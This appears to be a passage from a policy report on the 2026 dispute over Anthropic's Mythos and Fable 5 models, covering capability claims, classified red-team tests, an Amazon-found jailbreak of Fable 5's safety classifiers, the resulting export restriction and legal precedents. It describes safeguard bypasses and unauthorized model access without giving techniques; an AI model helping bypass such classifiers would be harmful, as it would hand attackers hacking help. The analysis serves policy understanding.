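Even some of the company's critics believed this warning. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that whenever Anthropic frightened people one had to ask whether it was a tactic, but that this time the danger was "more on the real side". He had not tested the model, but reasoned that models which write better code will also find more bugs, and so more ways to attack. A White House official told the reporters that the government would need a period of technical evaluation before using any new technology of this kind.

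### The objection to wider access

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, raising the total from about 50 to about 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on reports by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, officials worried that more users would increase the risk of misuse. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model.

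The worry about misuse was reasonable. On the day of the announcement, a small group of people in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission. This was a failure of Anthropic's main safeguard, which was controlling who could use the model.

Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations. Outsiders could not check who was right, because they knew neither Anthropic's computing capacity nor how much of it officials planned to use.

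The first reason, fear of misuse, implies that the White House accepted Anthropic's claim that the model could do serious harm but doubted that the company could contain the danger. The second reason would apply to any useful product in short supply, so it doesn't show whether officials believed the claim. It also meant that the government was a customer with an interest in how many other customers there were.

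The objection put pressure on Anthropic but was not a legal control. BIS had not put the model on the control list or sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, and the reports mention no order. Anthropic could apparently have added the 70 organisations anyway, but it had good reasons not to, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court and trying to repair its relations with the rest of the administration.

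On 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, which was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of work with the US government and others, and that each new member would have to meet security requirements before getting access. Neither side explained publicly whether the White House had changed its mind, or why. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models.

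In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would need much stronger protections against misuse to release a model this capable to the public. It said it had not yet built them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public.

### The test on classified systems

American intelligence agencies also tried Mythos on their own networks. The two public accounts of this test differ on the most important point.

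Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the first account on 11 June at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified ..." in hours rather than weeks.

The second came twelve days later from an anonymous official in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, during a test that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies carried out together through Project Glasswing. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time.

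Finding a vulnerability is not the same as breaking into a system, and "certain vulnerabilities" could mean far less than "almost all" systems. Neither source is ideal. Warner was repeating a private remark, and a dramatic example helped his case that Congress should require tests of new models before release. The anonymous official may have wanted to play down weaknesses in the government's most secret networks. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

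Many people on social media took Warner to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA from outside. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

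Those conditions would matter a great deal. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the testers probably began with access that a foreign attacker would first have to obtain. It would also help to know how much the agencies' own hackers contributed and what they could have found with an older model. Without that comparison, even the results Warner described might reflect the state of the networks as much as Mythos's abilities.

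According to both accounts, American agencies ran the model against real government systems and it quickly found weaknesses. The US government therefore had its own evidence for at least part of Anthropic's capability claim. It is unknown how many officials outside the intelligence agencies had access to that evidence.

### The case against the warning

Some experts suspected from the start that the warning was a marketing ploy. By June, sceptics could also cite evidence, much of which Epoch AI collected in its review.

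They noted that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests, including "The Last Ones", and had launched without causing a disaster. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. If so, anyone could already download a model with much of the dangerous capability.

Experts have checked curl, a program for transferring data, exceptionally often, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

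Larger budgets may explain some of the rest. The Glasswing partners had up to $100 million of free use, so they could search far more code than before. They might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model.

Sceptics can also cite Anthropic's own documents. The Firefox test in the system card left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, and almost every success used the same two flaws. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in April that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese open-weight models to catch up a year to a year and a half after that. Clark used this forecast to argue that defenders should hurry, whereas American encryption companies had once cited foreign competition to argue against controls.

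### What the tests could and could not settle

The sceptics were mostly wrong about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The margins of error overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But the two models appeared tied partly because some tests used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because some were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. When Anthropic removed the two flaws exploited most often in the Firefox test, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

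The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. After the launch, the 21 notable organisations that Epoch AI examined disclosed 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. By early June, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The search was productive, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers how much was due to the quality of the model and how much to the money behind it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank assessment, concludes nearly the opposite, that finding unknown flaws was the model's most important advance.

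The security company XBOW came closest to a direct comparison. Its ten experts found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos was less impressive at tasks that needed judgment, and expensive. XBOW thought giving GPT-5.5 more time would often produce equal or better results for less money. An attacker on a budget might therefore choose GPT-5.5, in which case restricting Mythos alone would achieve less than its test scores suggest.

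No published test included a well-defended network with people monitoring it, which is what a foreign intelligence service would most want to break into. Most of the flaws behind Anthropic's original claim were also still secret. The company had promised to reveal the documents behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August, more than two months after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

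## Whose account did the US government accept when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters designed to block the model's hacking abilities. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had required a licence for both, and within hours Anthropic shut them down worldwide. The department let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

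The government has not published technical evidence for the restriction. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic, a few letters and public posts, and unnamed officials and company insiders who have an interest in defending their own side. These accounts mostly match on the dates but differ on how serious the problem was and who refused to deal with it.

### What Anthropic said about Fable 5's safeguards

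Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's filters, which it calls classifiers, as smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the reply when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, so someone who gets a request past the classifiers can still be far from obtaining anything dangerous.

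A jailbreak can succeed against this design without giving an attacker much. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company had said at the launch that people would find narrow ones, and it suspected that no developer could prevent them all.

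Officials had some reason to be sceptical, because only a week before the launch Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough protections. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced by then, but the change was still abrupt.

### Suspicion before the release

Officials were already worried about who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports identified the company as SK Telecom, and SK replied that there was no basis for linking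 it with China.

The administration considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic cut off the company's access, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of this. The administration said it had threatened Anthropic with controls, while a source close to the company said no threat had been necessary.

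The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted a restriction before anyone had reported a fault in the new safeguards. The NSA had been using Mythos Preview since April, so it did not need to rely on Anthropic's claims about what this family of models could do.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy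 also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is not publicly known which companies called or whether they had tested the model themselves.

A source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things, but they did not persuade officials. President Trump approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find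 cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the deemed export rule, the requirement covered a Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, Americans included, by about 10 p.m.

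### Three reasons for one letter

Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The regulation requires a finding of this risk by BIS, and Lutnick did not give the facts behind it. Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

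In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said that the Commerce Department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This condition suggests that officials were also worried about the model's underlying abilities. If the only problem had been a faulty filter, Anthropic could have repaired it, and the state of the government's defences would not have mattered.

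The next day, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a third reason. A person familiar with the matter said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. This would fit the legal ground in the letter better than a jailbreak does, but it was unclear which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

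When Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, officials were probably worried about who had access to the model, or who might get it. The jailbreak alone cannot explain the restriction, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and the partners who had it were using it for security work with Anthropic's permission.

### The accounts side by side

Officials and people close to Anthropic told reporters incompatible stories about the week.

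| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on 9 June | The company failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June | The government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release |
| Talks on 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to get the company to withdraw the model | The government gave no warning before it set a 90-minute deadline |
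| Response to the bypass | Amodei refused to fix it | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Seriousness of the bypass | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It found minor flaws that other models could also find |

The executive order was voluntary and a week old when Fable 5 came out, and agencies had until August to set up the process it called for, so it is hard to know what following it would have involved. Anthropic's side also gave Axios slightly inconsistent accounts of the release. One source said the government had not objected, while the company said it had received explicit approval. Officials who did not object might not have thought they were endorsing the safeguards.

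David Sacks, the White House adviser who had said in April that the danger from Mythos was probably real, made the most detailed public statement from the government's side. In a post on 13 June he wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The next day, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Both accusations are about how the company reacted to the report, and neither shows how much the bypass would have helped an attacker.

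Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It said that the flaws in Amazon's report were minor and that Fable 5 had given the kind of help that people who defend computer systems get from AI every day. The company later tested other models and reported that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws.

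Amazon declined to discuss its contacts. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". This leaves open whether officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5 or Jassy had volunteered the result. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which makes its report more believable than one from an ordinary competitor. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so its interests were mixed.

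Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had advised American negotiators on the intrusion-software rule, read Amazon's report. She told Axios that officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. She is the best-placed outside witness, although Anthropic gave her the report. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restriction. The letter is good evidence of industry opinion but adds little to what is known about the bypass.

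Anthropic has the stronger case about what Fable 5 produced for Amazon's researchers. It named the other models it had tested, an expert who had read the report agreed with it, and officials published nothing to contradict it. But officials could accept all of that and still worry, because the safeguards had failed to stop something they were meant to stop, and a method that gets harmless answers might get dangerous ones after more work. Anthropic would reply that this is why it had set the safeguards to block requests well short of dangerous ones. The two sides disagree about how far somebody could have extended the method, and neither has published enough for outsiders to judge.

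### Which of Anthropic's claims did officials believe?

Officials accepted that Mythos was dangerous. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first. This is close to what Anthropic had been claiming since April. Even while arguing for Fable 5's return, the company maintained that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model.

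Officials did not necessarily rely on the developer. By June, American intelligence agencies and UK AISI had tested an earlier version themselves. Mayer Brown criticized the letter's legal reasoning but thought the finding of risk had a factual basis in the public record.

The timing also shows that the warning was not enough by itself. Officials took the April warning seriously but imposed no legal control for two months, until the day after Jassy's call. Anthropic's warning and the government's own tests may have convinced officials that a failure of the safeguards would matter, and Amazon's report may have convinced them that the safeguards had failed. Sacks's post fits this reading. He used the company's own warnings against it by reminding readers that Anthropic had always said safety must come first.

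On this reading, officials rejected the safeguard claim, at least temporarily. They may never have fully accepted it, given the NSA's position before the launch. But whoever handled the release had let it go ahead, and the Amazon report is the best-documented new information they received between Tuesday and Friday.

On availability, Anthropic argued that anyone could get the same answers from other models, but it did not argue that other models matched everything Mythos 5 could do. An official could therefore agree that GPT-5.5 would have found the flaws described in Amazon's report and still want to restrict Fable 5 because of the much greater abilities behind its filters. Officials who reasoned this way would have considered Anthropic's claim irrelevant rather than false.

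US officials' claim that no other model reached the Mythos bar is hard to check because they released no comparison. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several published tests and stayed on sale throughout June. Mythos 5 was newer, though, and may have been well ahead of GPT-5.5.

They were selective about Amazon's account too. Jassy had said that he was worried about all frontier models, and they restricted one company's.

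### Kessler's testimony

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone would not have prevented Lutnick from answering them.

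Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest public answer at a budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about Jassy, he would neither confirm nor deny that the contact had taken place. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that other parts of the Commerce Department did that work, and cited CAISI.

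Kessler may well have been right that the government had an evaluation. CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, and Anthropic said the government had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Officials could have had a finished assessment of the model's abilities when Jassy called.

It is unclear whether the government assessed the bypass itself. Less than a day and a half separated the start of Jassy's contacts from the letter, and officials set their deadline several hours before they sent the letter. A competent team could have reproduced a simple jailbreak in that time, but no official has said that one did. If the earlier evaluation had already shown that releasing the model was an unacceptable risk, the government would have had strong reason to object before 9 June. Kessler's denial is therefore compatible with Amazon's report having triggered the decision,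 even if the report was not the whole basis for it.

CAISI's opinion makes his answer more puzzling. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in quoting CAISI's most favourable words, and researchers can admire safeguards while thinking the remaining risk too high. But if the report is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler cited, thought highly of safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate.

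Kessler also had reason to stress the government's own work, because a customer of Anthropic had already sued over the letter. He acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter. A committee from four US departments made the decision to list NSO in 2021. In June 2026 the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off, so no other agency had a formal opportunity to challenge the evidence.

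### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. They also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such guardrails are impossible for any current model.

The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 American companies and agencies. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick kept the right to change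 the list of partners at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of approved users more than a filter. It also suggests that they did not object to the dangerous abilities when the users were American companies and agencies the government had chosen.

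Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5. The company says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that in the few remaining cases the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and does not predict how well the safeguards will block new ones. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work.

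When the filter around Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8, though less capable, is one of the models that could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. The repair closed a gap in the filter, but if Anthropic is right, it may have changed little about what an attacker could get from the company's products. The repair would have been almost useless to officials who cared only about the flaws in Amazon's report, so the government was presumably concerned about what else the gap might have let through.

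On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and was withdrawing the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not publish the evaluation. In his letter to the company, described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

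- detect and deal with security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

He added that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic's own list of promises was longer. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the government's testers, and computing power for their research. It would also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and show them its reports on attackers before publication. Some of this continued work it had been doing for nearly two years. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing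 tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. There was no agreed scale in June, so officials and the company could describe the same report in opposite terms.

The underlying model did not change between 12 and 30 June, so officials must have changed their minds about the safeguards, decided that Anthropic's cooperation was worth more than the restriction, or found that their own defences were ready sooner than expected. The terms mostly support the first two explanations. Cooperation seems to have mattered a good deal, since two of Lutnick's three conditions concern the company's dealings with the government. Even after he withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials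 before giving Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners.

### The effect on allied governments

The legal ground was military intelligence in a few hostile countries, but the licence requirement applied to every country. Anthropic already prohibited people in China from using its products, so the users who lost access because of the letter were mostly Americans and people in friendly countries.

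The European Union had been negotiating for weeks to use Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost that access days later. In Britain, Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

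As written, the letter also applied to foreign government testers. UK AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it examine the repaired version. Chatham House argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence about what such models can do. Excluding UK AISI would also have removed one of the few bodies that could have checked both Anthropic's account and the US government's.

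At the G7 summit in France the following week, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. The partial relief of 26 June covered only American organisations.

### Was the restriction really about Anthropic?

Many observers suspected the safeguards were a pretext. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, and it had lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws. The previous October, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get regulations that suited it.

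Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June decision, and a White House official told Axios the same. Other comments in the Axios article make these denials harder to accept in full. One official said that "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor and that the people who wanted to give it another chance felt betrayed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a better attitude might be enough. The administration was also annoyed that Anthropic, after the shutdown, had enlisted a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". Officials who discount an expert's view because of the expert's politics are not judging the evidence on its merits.

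Several facts count against the idea that the restrictions were simply a vendetta, though. In the weeks before the release, officials approved many new Mythos users and apparently let Fable 5 go ahead, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were trying to ruin Anthropic. The report that set off the crisis came from one of the company's largest investors. The administration also lifted the controls in under three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court, so it did not require Anthropic to give in on autonomous weapons or surveillance first.

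The closest comparison is the government's treatment of OpenAI. On 26 June, the day the government partly lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the model could do and limited the release at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit nine days earlier, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Officials were evidently worried about powerful models in general, as Jassy had urged them to be, and were willing to inconvenience a company they were on better terms with.

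But OpenAI got a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic got an order three days after its own. This may be partly because OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's experience. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* reports that he presented the restriction as progress towards rules for everyone. The request to OpenAI also came after two weeks of complaints that the government had singled out one company, so officials had a reason to appear even-handed.

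The old disputes probably did not create the concern about Fable 5, but they made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation of it. To accept that the bypass was minor, officials had to trust the company's judgment for a few days while somebody checked. Many had already decided not to trust it, and the row over the South Korean company was only weeks old. Anthropic had its own reasons to settle quickly. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near a trillion dollars, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of the government switching off its models again could have hindered the sale.

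## Can courts or legislatures test the government's judgment?

As far as the public record shows, no court or congressional committee has examined the government evaluation that Kessler cited to defend the June 2026 restriction.

Someone who wants to overturn an export control can argue that officials were wrong about the danger, that the control violates freedom of speech, or that Congress never gave the agency the power it used. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges would not second-guess officials about the danger, but some took the free-speech argument seriously, and the government nearly had to prove its case as a result.

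### Karn's book and disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

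Officials explained that the disk held each cipher in a separate file, and that a programmer could easily turn these files into working programs. Someone with the book had to type the code in first. Karn thought the distinction made no sense for security, because any careful typist abroad could reproduce the disk's contents from the book. He sued in September 1995.

Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case six months later in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). Arms export law barred courts from reviewing the government's decision to put an item on the munitions list, so Richey did not consider whether the disk was more dangerous than the book. On free speech, he assumed that source code could be speech but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so he applied a fairly lenient test. He accepted the president's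 judgment that the spread of encryption would harm the country, and called the dispute a "political question" for Congress and the president.

An appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in January 1997 because President Clinton had just moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list, and it was unclear whether courts could review that department's decisions. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any judge had decided whether officials had good reason to treat the disk differently from the book.

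### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code and a paper describing it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that an author should not need the government's permission to publish. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and rarely allow it.

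A federal judge in San Francisco agreed with Bernstein, and an appeals court did too in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority held that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. It found that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let an applicant appeal to a court. The lack of judicial review helped Bernstein win, although a ban on such review had defeated Karn's challenge to the listing.

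In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling in his favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which left the opinion with no binding force. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place. The rehearing was never held, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but needed a licence to post most of the programs online. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly a device for getting a computer to do something.

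In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), an appeals court reversed this decision and held that source code is protected speech even though it also works as a device. The government could still restrict it for national security reasons, but would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would reduce them. The judges said the record did not settle this and sent the case back. By then the government had relaxed the rules, and no court later heard the evidence.

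Of the three encryption cases, Junger's came closest to making officials prove the danger. But he was an author who wanted to publish source code, while Anthropic keeps Fable 5's code and weights secret and sells access to its answers. Anyone relying on his case would first have to persuade a judge that the First Amendment protects those answers or a customer's right to receive them.

### What the 2018 Act keeps out of court

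Congress has since answered the question that Karn's appeal left open. A section of the 2018 Act, U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people sue over arbitrary government decisions and requires agencies to consult the public before making rules. An older volume of the U.S. Code shows the same exemption in the previous export law. A company therefore cannot bring the usual kind of lawsuit to argue that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had too little evidence.

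A company can get a hearing if BIS tries to fine it. Under the previous law, according to the National Academies, getting a review of an enforcement action was "far easier" than getting one of a purely administrative decision. But Anthropic would have had to defy the letter and risk prosecution to get such a hearing, and the hearing might have dealt only with whether it had disobeyed.

Courts can still hear claims that an agency has violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Most legal criticism of the June letter was about those powers.

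### The two legal grounds

The letter's first ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the 2018 Act's power to impose interim controls on new technologies. The second was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), the military-intelligence rule.

The problem with the first ground is that, under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary may impose interim controls only on technology that the government has already "identified" through the Act's interagency process. Kessler's view that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review may be right for the military-intelligence rule, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4817. The government could reply that BIS asked for comments in 2018 on AI as a possible emerging technology. But BIS was asking which parts of the field it should control, so it is hard to argue that it had identified anything like Fable 5.

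Section 4817 also borrows exceptions from the law on economic sanctions, including one that protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack, but the section Lutnick cited incorporates it. If a court decided that an AI model or its answers were informational materials, the first ground might fail altogether.

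The second ground needs less preparation, but it is a poor fit for the letter's worldwide scope. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers countries in its most restricted groups. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS often sends is-informed letters but had never sent one this broad.

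The government could defend the scope by pointing out that the rule covers diversion as well as direct use. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in another country or pay someone there to do it. This argument is fair for a product that almost anyone could sign up for, but it could also justify a worldwide licence requirement for most software sold online.

### Is using a model an export?

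Both grounds also depend on treating a model as "technology" and its use as an export. An ordinary user of Fable 5 typed a question and received an answer, but not the model's code or weights.

According to Mayer Brown, the 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The design for a missile's guidance system qualifies because it is information about how to make a particular item. The letter did not name any controlled item that Fable 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The word "models" appears in the regulations' definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996.

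The objection about remote use is stronger. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also said in 2016 that releasing technology means revealing it, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable, though Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

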